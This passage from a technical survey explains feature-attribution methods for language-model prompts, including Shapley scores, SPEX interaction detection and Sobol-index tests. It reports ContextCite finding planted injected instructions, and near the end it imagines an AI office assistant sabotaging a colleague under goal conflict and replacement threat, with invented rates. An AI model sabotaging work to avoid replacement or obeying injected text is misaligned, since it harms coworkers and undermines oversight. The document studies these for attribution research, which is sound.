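The gradient correctly predicts the direction of the output's change if the input change is small enough, and the limit depends on how quickly the slope changes. If the slope at the input is g and changes by at most β per unit of input, the prediction is correct as long as the size of the input change is less than 2|g|/β. With a slope of 1 and β = 10, the direction is guaranteed for changes below 0.2. A user who has only the gradient doesn't know β, so they can't calculate this limit.

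In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar condition by asking what a reader learns from an explanation. Before seeing it, the reader knows the model's output for one input and the class of functions the model belongs to. They call the explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can match any gradient in a tiny neighbourhood of the input and do anything outside it. Limiting the size of the slopes isn't enough to fix this, but gradients become informative if the slopes also change slowly, or if the developer certifies a region around the input where they do.

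### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

The three curves were chosen to make the scores fail, and the scores might predict better for a trained model. For a linear model, an input's score is its slope times the input's value minus its average. A below-average salary therefore gets a negative score if a higher salary would help. Users who read only the sign will make mistakes even with a model this simple, but they can calculate the slope exactly from the score if they also know the average.

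This correction answers one published criticism. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the function x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4, where raising x₂ always lowers the output. It finds that the Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is uniform between 2 and 5, but 12 if it is uniform between 2 and 8, and concludes that the score can't guide someone who wants to change x₂. But 4 is above the average in the first case and below it in the second, so a user who takes this into account correctly infers in both cases that raising x₂ lowers the output.

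The correction stops working when a function rises over part of its range and falls over another. Suppose the output is x² and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, so the average output is 1/3. At x = 0.3 the output is 0.09 and the score is −0.24. Since 0.3 is above the average input of 0, the negative score suggests that raising x would lower the output, but it would raise the output. The predicted direction is wrong everywhere between −0.58 and 0.58, which is 58% of the range.

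For a simple family of polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. Their proof also needs the baseline to have an average of zero, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

A model's behaviour on distant inputs can also affect attribution scores when the model has an ordinary design. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies functions that apply different linear formulas in different regions. For example, a lender's model might rate existing customers by their payment history and new customers by their salary. Raising an existing customer's salary would not change the output. But the Shapley calculation sometimes averages over new and existing customers when it measures the effect of salary, so the salary formula affects the score. If half of all customers are new and the inputs are independent, the existing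 customer's salary gets a quarter of the score it would get if the salary formula applied to everyone.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used 20 examples to test whether the scores predicted how the output would respond to changes in an input. Rules based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as random guessing. These results are better evidence about practice than the theorem is, since nobody designed the networks to mislead. They are imprecise for any single network, because a success rate measured on 20 examples has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

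### Inputs that are only on or off

The proof requires input values that the user isn't asking about, where the model can behave differently. Continuous inputs have such values, but three possible values are enough. Suppose an input takes values A, B and C with equal probability, its current value is A, and the user wants to know what changing it to B would do. Whether the model's output at B is higher or lower than at A, any attribution score is possible, depending on the output at C. Asking what would happen if one word in a prompt were replaced with another is a question of this kind, because thousands of other words could also take its place.

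A mask entry has only two values. So for a sum of functions that each depend on one entry, with the empty prompt as the baseline, each sentence's score is exactly the effect of removing it. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to masks.

Interactions bring the problem back. Suppose the value function v is 0 for an empty prompt and 1 for a prompt with two sentences, and has the same value for either sentence alone. Both Shapley values are then ½, whatever that value is:

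| v with neither | v with either one | v with both | Shapley value of each | Change in v when one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

The first two rows are the AND and OR prompts. The third can occur with a graded score, such as a log-probability, if each sentence supports the answer by itself but the two together are confusing. So you can't infer even the direction of the change from a score of ½. For masks, unlike for continuous inputs, how misleading the scores can be depends on how much the parts interact.

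*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example, with two on/off inputs, of the earlier objection that an irrelevant input can get the largest score. The output is 1 whenever the first input is on. When the first is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if the second is off. If both inputs are on, and the experimenter sets missing inputs on or off with equal probability and averages the outputs, the first input gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.25. But turning off only the first changes the output from 1 to 1.5, while turning off only the second leaves it at 1.

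Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. They propose value functions based on whether a set of inputs guarantees the output. If v is 1 when a set guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, the first input in their example scores 1 and the second scores 0. These scores correctly identify the input that can change the output, but they don't show whether the output would rise or fall.

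### Can better assumptions rescue the scores?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, regard the impossibility theorem as a result of very general assumptions about the model. They show what happens when the model is nearly linear. Take a method that is complete and linear, gives zero to inputs that never matter, and changes its scores only slightly when the model changes slightly. Its scores then equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error of at most

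L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of inputs, M is the largest curvature of the model, and L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. If M is close to zero, the scores do predict the effect of a change. Because the bound grows with the number of inputs, it guarantees little for a long prompt unless the curvature is tiny.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that completeness is too restrictive, and they build a method without it. They assign scores to functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then approximate the model as a sum of these functions. In the simplest version, the score of an input is the average output when that input stays fixed and the others vary. Dropping completeness this way does not solve the user's problem. With only one input, there are no others to vary, so the score is just the output, and the rising, falling and flat models above would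 all score 0.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at one input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. In a deep tree, those outputs can change while the tree still fits any finite sample elsewhere. The result holds even for sums of trees that each use a single feature, where SHAP recovers each tree's contribution exactly. Limiting tree depth makes SHAP informative.

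"Informative" is a weak requirement, because an explanation meets it by reducing the complexity of the set of possible functions at all. SHAP is informative about functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid (including functions of on/off inputs), because a user can calculate the average output from the scores and the output. The user can't work out from that average what removing one sentence would do. The negative results matter more, because they mean that the scores don't make the set of possible functions any simpler. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act unless developers also disclose how simple or stable the model is.

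Another approach excludes distant inputs from the calculation. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) has the user choose an alternative input and considers only values between it and the current one. If the two inputs differ in only one part, that part's score is exactly the difference between the two outputs. If they differ in several parts, the scores add up to that difference, but interactions between parts can still make the scores inaccurate for a change to only some of them.

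Amoukou and Brunel instead group cases by how much prediction accuracy falls when each input is left out, and explain each case by its group's average. Ideally, the lender's existing customers would form one group, in which salary would get a score of zero. These scores measure how much an input matters, but not whether changing it would raise or lower the output.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on changed inputs. In the one-input example, a single run at 0.2 returns 0.1 for the rising model, −0.1 for the falling one and 0 for the flat one. For questions about a whole neighbourhood, Bilodeau and colleagues sample many changed inputs and prove that enough samples give a reliable answer. Their version takes about 20,000 runs of the model, which is practical for a small network but requires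 a lot of compute for a large language model with a long prompt. A narrower question, such as how removing one sentence changes the log-probability of a response, takes only two runs.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply direct querying to explanations that select parts of the input. They keep only the selected parts, add back up to r others at random, and count how often the prediction stays the same. In one case, the regions that LIME selected from a photograph let an image model recognize a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more regions changed the prediction to a coral reef.

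To estimate this rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, the method needs

number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, and keeping it to at most 1 point takes 18,445. Neither number depends on the length of the input or on the method that produced the explanation.

The rate weights every possible addition equally, and most possible additions are large. If 100 parts are left to choose from and r is 3, about 97% of the samples add exactly three parts. An explanation could therefore have a high rate even if adding one particular part alone would change the prediction.

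## How few inputs do language models depend on, and how much do those inputs interact?

A language model could compute a parity, a majority vote or a count of complaints. Researchers investigate which of these real outputs resemble by removing random parts of real prompts and testing how well short explanations predict the result. Most of these experiments use small open models, and the results depend heavily on the task.

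### Two sentences out of 98

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested additive explanations on questions about documents and on news summaries. Their method, ContextCite, deletes each sentence of the context with probability one half and records the log-odds of the original response. It then fits one score per sentence with the lasso, which sets most scores to exactly zero.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression needs at least 99 masks to fit 98 scores and a constant, but ContextCite used only 32. That was enough because two sentences dominated, and each of the four ways to keep or remove them appears in about eight of 32 random masks. The log-odds fell into four clusters, one for each combination. Removing both sentences had about the same effect as adding the effects of removing each one alone,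 so the behaviour could be explained both by a few inputs and by an additive model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether this was typical by deleting one sentence at a time and counting the sentences whose deletion changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. The count was usually small, both for news articles averaging 32 sentences and for Wikipedia articles averaging 103. But this test misses any fact that the context states twice, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

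In another experiment, Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles more accurately when given only the 8 to 128 highest-scoring sentences than when given the whole article. A small part of the article was therefore often enough for a good answer. But some answers must have changed for accuracy to rise, so the selected sentences didn't always reproduce the original answer.

The clearest cases of dependence on one sentence are attacks, where someone plants an instruction in a document to control the response. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. It did so less often for the smaller Phi-3-mini, in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks generated by an optimization program. In one miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and the top score went to a sentence about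 a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so ContextCite had found a real cause that the experimenters had not planted.

On passages from DROP, a set of questions that require counting and arithmetic, additive scores for single words predicted the effects of deletions less accurately than scores for sentences had on other tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words may depend on each other more than sentences do. An additive fit can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure interactions.

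### How SPEX finds interactions

SPEX, the method by Kang and colleagues, chooses masks that make the large Fourier coefficients easy to identify, so it can find the largest interactions without listing every one. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each large one involves at most about five parts of the input.

**Coded masks.** SPEX draws eight random subsets of the prompt's parts. It makes one mask for each possible selection of these subsets, switching each part's state once for every selected subset that contains it. Eight subsets allow 2⁸ = 256 selections, so SPEX makes 256 masks.

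A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs sorts the effects into 256 bins and gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. An effect's bin depends only on whether each of the eight subsets contains an odd or even number of the effect's members, so two different effects share a bin with probability 1/256. If 100 effects are large, each has roughly a two-thirds chance of being the only large one in its bin.

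**Identifying an effect.** The size of a lone effect is now known, but not which parts are its members. To find them, SPEX switches the state of a chosen set of parts in all 256 masks and repeats the measurement. If the set contains an odd number of the effect's members, the effect's coefficient changes sign. In "Her acting never fails to impress", switching "never" reverses the sign of the interaction between "never" and "fails", but switching "impress" does not change it. Checking 1,000 words one by one would take 1,000 repeats. SPEX needs only about 50 to identify any effect with up to five members, because it takes its sets from an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy transmissions. For smaller effects, the spare repeats help correct errors.

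SPEX does this with three separate collections of random subsets, which raises the chance that an effect is alone in a bin at least once to about 97%. When SPEX identifies an effect, it subtracts that effect from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another effect alone in its bin, and the search continues until SPEX finds no more.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions. The table compares SPEX with the additive scores that best fit the models' outputs on randomly masked inputs.

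| Task | Parts | Number of parts | R², additive | R², SPEX | Effects SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews | words | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| Film reviews | words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP | words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP | words | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
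| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

SPEX had a higher R² at every length, but it left 29% of the variance unexplained for the longest reviews. It also found fewer effects in long reviews than in short ones, but long reviews may have many small effects that SPEX can't separate from noise. Those effects could account for the unexplained variance, so the lower count doesn't show that the model treats long reviews more simply.

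### How much of the variance comes from interactions

For short inputs, the same experiments allow a more exact answer. Just as the best additive R² equals the share of the main effects, the best R² using effects of up to two parts equals the share of main effects and pairs together. Kang and colleagues fitted explanations with effects of up to one, two, three and four parts. With 15 parts there are 1,941 such effects, counting the constant, and they used about 21,500 masks, so estimation error should be small. Subtracting each R² from the next gives the share of each size:

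| Parts in the effect | Film reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| one | 84% | 38% |
| two | 12% | 25% |
| three | 3% | 14% |
| four | 1% | 7% |
| five or more | 0% | 16% |
| Approximate mean dimension | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The mean dimension for HotpotQA treats every interaction in the last group as involving exactly five sentences, so the true value is higher if some involve more. The calculated value already exceeds the 1.35 to 2.0 that Hoyt and Owen found for the raw scores of their digit network. The two language tasks plausibly differ because a classifier can rate a short review largely by adding up positive and negative words, while a HotpotQA answer usually needs one fact to make another useful, as in the AND prompt. In one HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, the largest three-part interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators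 had marked as necessary.

ContextCite also did well on HotpotQA, which seems to conflict with a main-effect share of 38%. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences and scored log-odds, while Kang and colleagues inserted placeholders and scored the average log-probability per token. The two groups also used different models. Most importantly, the main test of ContextCite's predictions was a rank correlation, which measures whether the scores put masked prompts in the right order but not how far off the predictions are.

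Similar failures can also have different causes. Llama-3.2-3B did about as badly as GPT-4o mini on the altered trolley problem, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. Its largest negative scores fell on "pulling" and "lever", whereas GPT-4o mini's fell on "trolley". Its errors involved an interaction among the words "you haven't yet", in a sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever. That sentence should only have made the correct answer easier, but deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%. Most errors remained, so the sentence alone doesn't explain them.

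### Large interactions usually contain smaller ones

Butler and colleagues noticed that when SPEX found a large joint effect for three words, pairs of those words usually had large effects too. To measure this, they listed the largest effects on an output and, for each one, calculated the share of sets formed by removing one member that were also on the list. The average was above 80% for 20 film reviews rated by DistilBERT and 20 captioned images scored by CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

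That average somewhat overstates the pattern. Removing the only member of a main effect leaves the empty set, whose effect is the constant. The constant is nearly always large, so main effects nearly always count as 100%. In an example from Butler and colleagues, the list contains the constant, two main effects and one interaction between two parts. Only one of those two parts has its main effect on the list, but the average is still 7/8, or 88%. A stricter measure, the fraction of effects whose smaller subsets are all on the list, remained fairly high but fell as the list grew.

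Still, the pattern distinguishes these outputs from parities such as the lamp prompt, and it makes interactions easier to find. ProxySPEX, a method Butler and colleagues built on this pattern, fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs for random masks. These are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree splits first on the part of the input that most improves its predictions, then on a second part that matters given whether the first is masked. It can therefore find a pair of words easily if one of them has an effect by itself.

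ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. Take a tree for the AND prompt that predicts 0 if the first sentence is missing and otherwise checks the second, predicting 1 if it is present and 0 if not. With s = +1 for a kept sentence and −1 for a removed one, the lower branch is

½ + ½s₂

The other branch is 0. At the top of the tree, the rule is to average the two branches and add s₁ times half their difference:

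¼ + ¼s₂ + s₁(¼ + ¼s₂) = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂

This is the expansion found earlier for the AND prompt. Applying the same rule to every tree and adding the results gives the coefficients of the whole collection.

The ProxySPEX experiments covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts. On average, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than additive fits, and it needed about a tenth as many masks as SPEX. For the reviews and images, about 200 coefficients matched the R² of the full collection of trees. This number measures how far the trees can be simplified, and the model's output may contain further effects that the trees missed.

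ProxySPEX works less well when large interactions occur without smaller effects among the same parts of the input. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function consisting only of ten random interactions of five parts each, and the trees predicted it poorly. Checking any one part alone doesn't improve the predictions, so a tree has no good way to start.

### Few interactions can involve many inputs

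A list of 200 effects is a few-interaction explanation, but it puts only loose limits on how many inputs matter. If each effect involves at most five parts of the input, the list could come from only eight parts, because eight parts have 218 subsets of one to five members. It could also cover 1,000 parts, if every effect involves five parts and no two effects share any.

The pattern Butler and colleagues found narrows this range. If every subset of a listed interaction is also listed, then every part in an interaction also has a main effect on the list, so 200 effects can involve at most 200 parts. In a review of 256 to 512 words, 200 parts could still be most of the text.

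An analyst could use the coefficients to calculate the closed index of any set of words, relative to the variance the list explains, and then look for the smallest set that reaches 0.9. The number of coefficients alone isn't enough to determine the size of that set.

### Every version of one prompt

SPEX and ProxySPEX estimate effects from samples, but researchers can test every combination when a prompt has few enough parts. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this for the question "3+2=". They took ten worked examples, five correct and five wrong, and placed every subset of them before the question, with either one of seven instructions or none. This makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. For each prompt, they divided the probability that the next token was "5" by its probability when the model received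 only the question.

An additive model explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B (the abstract gives the second figure as 77%). Because the experiment includes every combination, these figures are the shares of the main effects, and interactions account for the remaining 28% and 24%. The coefficients that Lauziere and colleagues published also make it possible to calculate the first-order index of each part:

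| Part of the prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| choice of instruction | 2% | 63% |
| wrong example "2+2=3" | 32% | 0.2% |
| wrong example "1+3=2" | 19% | 6% |
| wrong example "1+2=4" | 7% | 1% |
| the other seven examples together | 12% | 6% |
| all interactions | 28% | 24% |

The two models have similar additive R² values for different reasons. Two wrong examples account for half the variance in Mistral-7B's output, and the instruction hardly matters. The instruction has the dominant effect on GPT-OSS-20B's output, mainly because of two of the seven instructions. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered the probability of "5" by about 67 percentage points on average, and "Ignore what I say next" lowered it by about 64. One possible reason is that the score counts only the next token, so a model that begins its answer with words gets a low score even if it would produce "5"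 soon after.

These indices also set a minimum number of parts that an explanation must include, because an explanation with an R² of 0.9 can omit only parts whose main effects total 10% or less. For Mistral-7B, it can omit at most seven of the 11 parts, so it must include at least four. For GPT-OSS-20B, it must include at least two. The true minimum could be higher, because omitting a part also loses its interactions with other parts.

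Lauziere and colleagues then added interactions among up to four examples, which raised R² to about 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for GPT-OSS-20B. They did not include interactions between the instruction and the examples, which may account for some of the remaining variance. Nearly all the important pairs contained at least one wrong example. When both were wrong, the interaction was positive in 11 of 14 pairs for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B. A second wrong example therefore tended to do less damage than the first, much as a second copy of a fact adds little in the OR prompt.

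All these results concern one sum, and even minor rewording might change them. In a 2026 study of 50 open models, Qin and colleagues made small changes to prompts, such as to capitalization or punctuation, and found that the interactions among words could change severely even when the output stayed the same. Fine-tuning, larger models, worked examples in the prompt, and dense architectures (in which every token passes through the whole network) all made interactions more stable, mainly those among few words. The study did not measure how many inputs matter, but it is a reason to be careful about applying a list of interactions from one prompt to a reworded version.

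### When an input explains an error, and when it doesn't

Explaining a mistake may be more useful to a developer than explaining a typical output. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four sets of tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a correct alternative that would have put the model back on track. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' raw scores to the input, using a method that passes the difference backward through the network, as gradient methods do.

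| Tasks | Model | Failures | Usable | Average input, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The researchers judged that the input scores were enough to show what had gone wrong in most of the usable cases of instruction-following, agent work and coding. The most common problem was that a relevant token had too little influence. For example, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, though it did in Qwen3-4B.

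Many mathematics errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 as the next digit, although the correct value is about 1.415. The input contained everything needed for the calculation and nothing misleading. The model made the mistake in the arithmetic, so dividing credit among the input tokens could not have located it.

In a separate test, masking about two high-scoring tokens on average was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. This suggests that changing very little of the input can prevent many errors. It doesn't show that the output depends on only two tokens, since thousands of others might also affect it.

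The selection of cases probably makes errors look more local than they are. Only about 196 of the 926 failures were usable, because a failure qualified only if replacing a single token led the model back to a correct solution and the model had preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. Errors that build up over several steps can't meet the first condition. People also judged whether the scores explained a failure, and plausible scores can convince a reader without being accurate.

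Tan and colleagues gave the same instruction-following failures to larger Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In most cases these models preferred the correct token, and the scores for the instruction's words shifted to favour it. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the smallest model had got all these cases wrong. But the scores barely changed with size in the cases that the larger models also got wrong, so the shift does seem related to the correction.

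### Why transformers favour low sensitivity

The experiments on film reviews and questions found mostly small interactions. There are theoretical reasons to expect this from transformers. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study average sensitivity, or total influence. For a yes/no output written as +1 or −1, they prove that the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the model's weights is, for very long inputs, at least

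average sensitivity / number of inputs

minus a small term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity, the ratio is 1, so even a tiny change to the weights ruins the result. For a majority vote, it is about 1/√n and approaches 0, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

A transformer's attention averages over many positions, so flipping one of n inputs changes the average only slightly. For every flip to reverse the answer, the network has to amplify these small differences. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalization, which divides a position's values by their spread and can magnify them greatly when the spread is small. This amplification also magnifies small errors in the weights.

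Training moves the weights in small steps and tends to settle where small changes to them barely increase the loss, so it rarely finds highly sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin assigned a random yes/no answer to each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of these strings. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was largest with the fewest training examples.

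Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer can't compute parity, and they also describe a four-layer transformer that can. Unlike earlier designs, it doesn't need unrealistic features such as position labels that depend on the length of the input. In their proof, one layer is limited because, at the last position, each part of the attention layer computes ratios of weighted sums of the inputs. This reduces an input of any length n to a fixed number of sums, and a yes/no function of a fixed number of sums can't have an average sensitivity much above √n.

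The theory still allows models to compute votes and sums, which depend on many inputs, so it does not imply that few inputs matter. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that it is limited to very long inputs, single outputs, and transformers in which every position can draw on every other. In most language models, each position draws only on earlier ones.

### Written-out reasoning changes the answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes parity much easier. To find the lamp's final state after 1,000 entries, a model can write the state after each entry in the log. Each step then depends only on the state just written and the next entry. Hahn and Rofin prove that for any process that updates a state as it reads, where the possible states form a fixed list, the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the input is. In their experiments,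 a transformer that wrote out these steps learned parity without becoming fragile, even for inputs of about 300 bits.

A few inputs therefore fully explain each step, but no small set of inputs fully explains the final answer. Suppose all 1,000 entries are switch presses. If the experimenter holds the written steps fixed, the last step depends only on the previous state and the last entry, so the other 999 entries seem irrelevant. If the model instead writes its steps again for every masked prompt, all 1,000 entries have a total index of 1.

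There is less reason to expect low sensitivity from reasoning models, because the theory limits what a transformer is likely to do in one step, and many simple steps can add up to a function that depends on everything in the prompt. It is unclear how often this happens. Few questions require computing a parity, and a model that reasons at length may instead use its steps to find the two relevant sentences and ignore the rest.

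Measuring it would require generating new reasoning for each masked prompt, which the experiments in this section did not do. Kang et al., Butler et al. and Cohen-Wang et al. scored the original answer or statement. Tan et al. followed a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through its training, but they compared single pairs of tokens on failures from an early version. The space for the model's reasoning was empty in their published Qwen3 examples.

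### What remains untested

The evidence on interactions comes mainly from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Butler and colleagues name 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama in their main text but a 3-billion-parameter version in their appendix. GPT-OSS-20B is larger, but Lauziere and colleagues tested it on only one sum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B with additive scores on news summaries and HotpotQA, where ContextCite again beat simpler methods, but they didn't measure interactions. The only closed model tested was GPT-4o mini, on a single puzzle. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these and may combine more of their input.

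The tasks were also narrow, and most had short answers that depend on a few facts, which favours few-input explanations. Summaries are an exception, but ContextCite explains them one sentence at a time. No experiment here measured interactions in a prompt with hundreds of worked examples. The closest experiment used ten, and the influence of a wrong example already depended on the others. With hundreds of examples, each might matter very little while the majority decides the output, so no short list would explain it. The agent tasks had long inputs, but Tan and colleagues examined only about 50 failures on those tasks and did not vary the inputs in combination.

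Misaligned behaviour raises the same question. Suppose a model acting as an office assistant sabotages a colleague's work in a test. The prompt gave it a goal that conflicts with the company's, and it also contained a message saying that another system would soon replace the model. To find out which of these caused the sabotage, an experimenter can write four versions of the prompt, with both elements, either one or neither, and run each many times. None of the experiments above did this for misaligned behaviour, so the following rates are invented:

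| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 0% | 10% |
| Goal conflict | 10% | 80% |

Removing either the threat or the conflict from the full prompt lowers the rate by 70 percentage points, so someone who tested only one of them could attribute the behaviour to that one. The four rates give a Fourier coefficient of 0.20 for each element and 0.15 for the pair. The conflict and the threat each account for 39% of the variance between the versions, and their interaction accounts for the other 22%.

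Individual runs are harder to predict than these rates, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The differences between the four versions account for only 55% of the variance among individual runs, and the rest is chance. The design also cannot measure the effect of anything that all four versions share. If the model sabotages its colleague only because every version describes it as ruthless, the analysis will not show this.

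## How can a claimed attribution be tested?

Anyone who can run the model can test the claim that a few sentences explain its response. For a prompt of 50 sentences, this test takes about 500 runs, while measuring the effect of every sentence takes about 13,000.

Suppose a prompt contains 50 sentences about a customer's complaint, followed by a shop's refund policy and a question asking whether the customer qualifies. The policy and the question stay fixed. The model answers "yes", and a colleague attributes this to sentences 12 ("She returned the kettle unopened") and 31 ("She bought it on 3 May"), overlooking sentence 44, which repeats the date. Let v be 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 otherwise, and assume it answers "yes" exactly when it has sentence 12 and at least one of sentences 31 and 44. We can then calculate every index exactly and see which tests would expose the mistake.

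### Testing the claimed set

To test the claim that only sentences 12 and 31 matter, we toss a coin for each of the 50 sentences to make a first mask. We make a second mask by copying the states of sentences 12 and 31 from the first and tossing new coins for the other 48. We then run the model on both masks, and repeat this for N pairs. If nothing outside the claimed set matters, the two outputs are equal in every pair. In general, the correlation between the paired outputs is the closed index of the set, as shown earlier.

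Janon, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators*, recommend the estimate

closed index ≈ (mean of v × v′ − M²) / (mean of (v² + v′²)/2 − M²)

where v and v′ are the two outputs in a pair and M is the mean of all 2N outputs. They prove that, for large samples, this makes the best possible use of the pairs.

The test takes 2N runs regardless of the prompt's length, so N = 256 requires 512 runs. For a set that explains nothing, the standard error is 1/√256, or about 0.06. The colleague's two sentences have a closed index of 11/15, or 0.73, and the variance formula from Janon and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.04. The estimate will usually fall between 0.65 and 0.82, so the claim fails at a threshold of 0.9.

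Standard errors are larger when the output rarely varies. If a model answered "yes" for only 2% of masks, most pairs would contain two "no" answers, and the standard error for a set with a closed index of 0.5 would be about 0.19.

Testing each further set takes fewer runs because it can reuse the masks from the first test. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives the total for K sets as (K + 1)N runs. Testing the claim with sentence 44 added would therefore take 256 more runs. The addition would raise the closed index to 1, but the tester has to find that sentence first.

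### Measuring every sentence

To find what the claim left out, draw two independent masks, A and B. For each sentence i, make a hybrid mask C that copies A except for the state of sentence i, which comes from B. Then

total index of i ≈ mean of [v(A) − v(C)]² / (2 Var(v))

first-order index of i ≈ mean of v(B) × [v(C) − v(A)] / Var(v)

The first formula is due to Jansen and the second to Saltelli. A and C can differ only in sentence i, so the first formula measures how much that sentence changes the output in varying company. B and C have only sentence i in common, so the second is a version of the paired test for a set of one. With n sentences, the design takes N(n + 2) runs, or 256 × 52 = 13,312 here. The exact values are:

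| Sentence | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (unopened) | 9/15 | 12/15 |
| 31 (date) | 1/15 | 4/15 |
| 44 (date again) | 1/15 | 4/15 |
| each of the other 47 | 0 | 0 |
| sum | 11/15 | 20/15 |

Sentence 44 stands out immediately, with the same indices as sentence 31.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight formulas for estimating the total index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating their indices.

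Choosing a formula for first-order indices takes more care. Jansen's formula for them uses the squared difference between v(B) and v(C). For an irrelevant sentence, C gives the same output as A, so the estimate depends on how closely the outputs of A and B, two unrelated masks, happen to match. With ordinary random masks and N = 256, its typical error is about 0.07. All 47 irrelevant sentences have the same error, so together they add an error of about 3 to a sum whose true value can't exceed 1. Saltelli's formula gives exactly zero for each irrelevant sentence. The software package *sensobol* (2021) uses Saltelli's formula for first-order indices and Jansen's for total indices by default.

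Because the masks only switch sentences on or off, A and B have the same state for sentence i half the time. C is then identical to A, so about 6,400 of the 13,312 runs repeat an earlier one. Forming C by always reversing the state of sentence i in A avoids these repeats and takes N(n + 1) = 13,056 runs. Both indices can then be calculated from the average change and the average squared change in v, as explained earlier. For sentence 12, this lowers the standard error of the total index from about 0.06 to 0.03, ignoring the error in Var(v).

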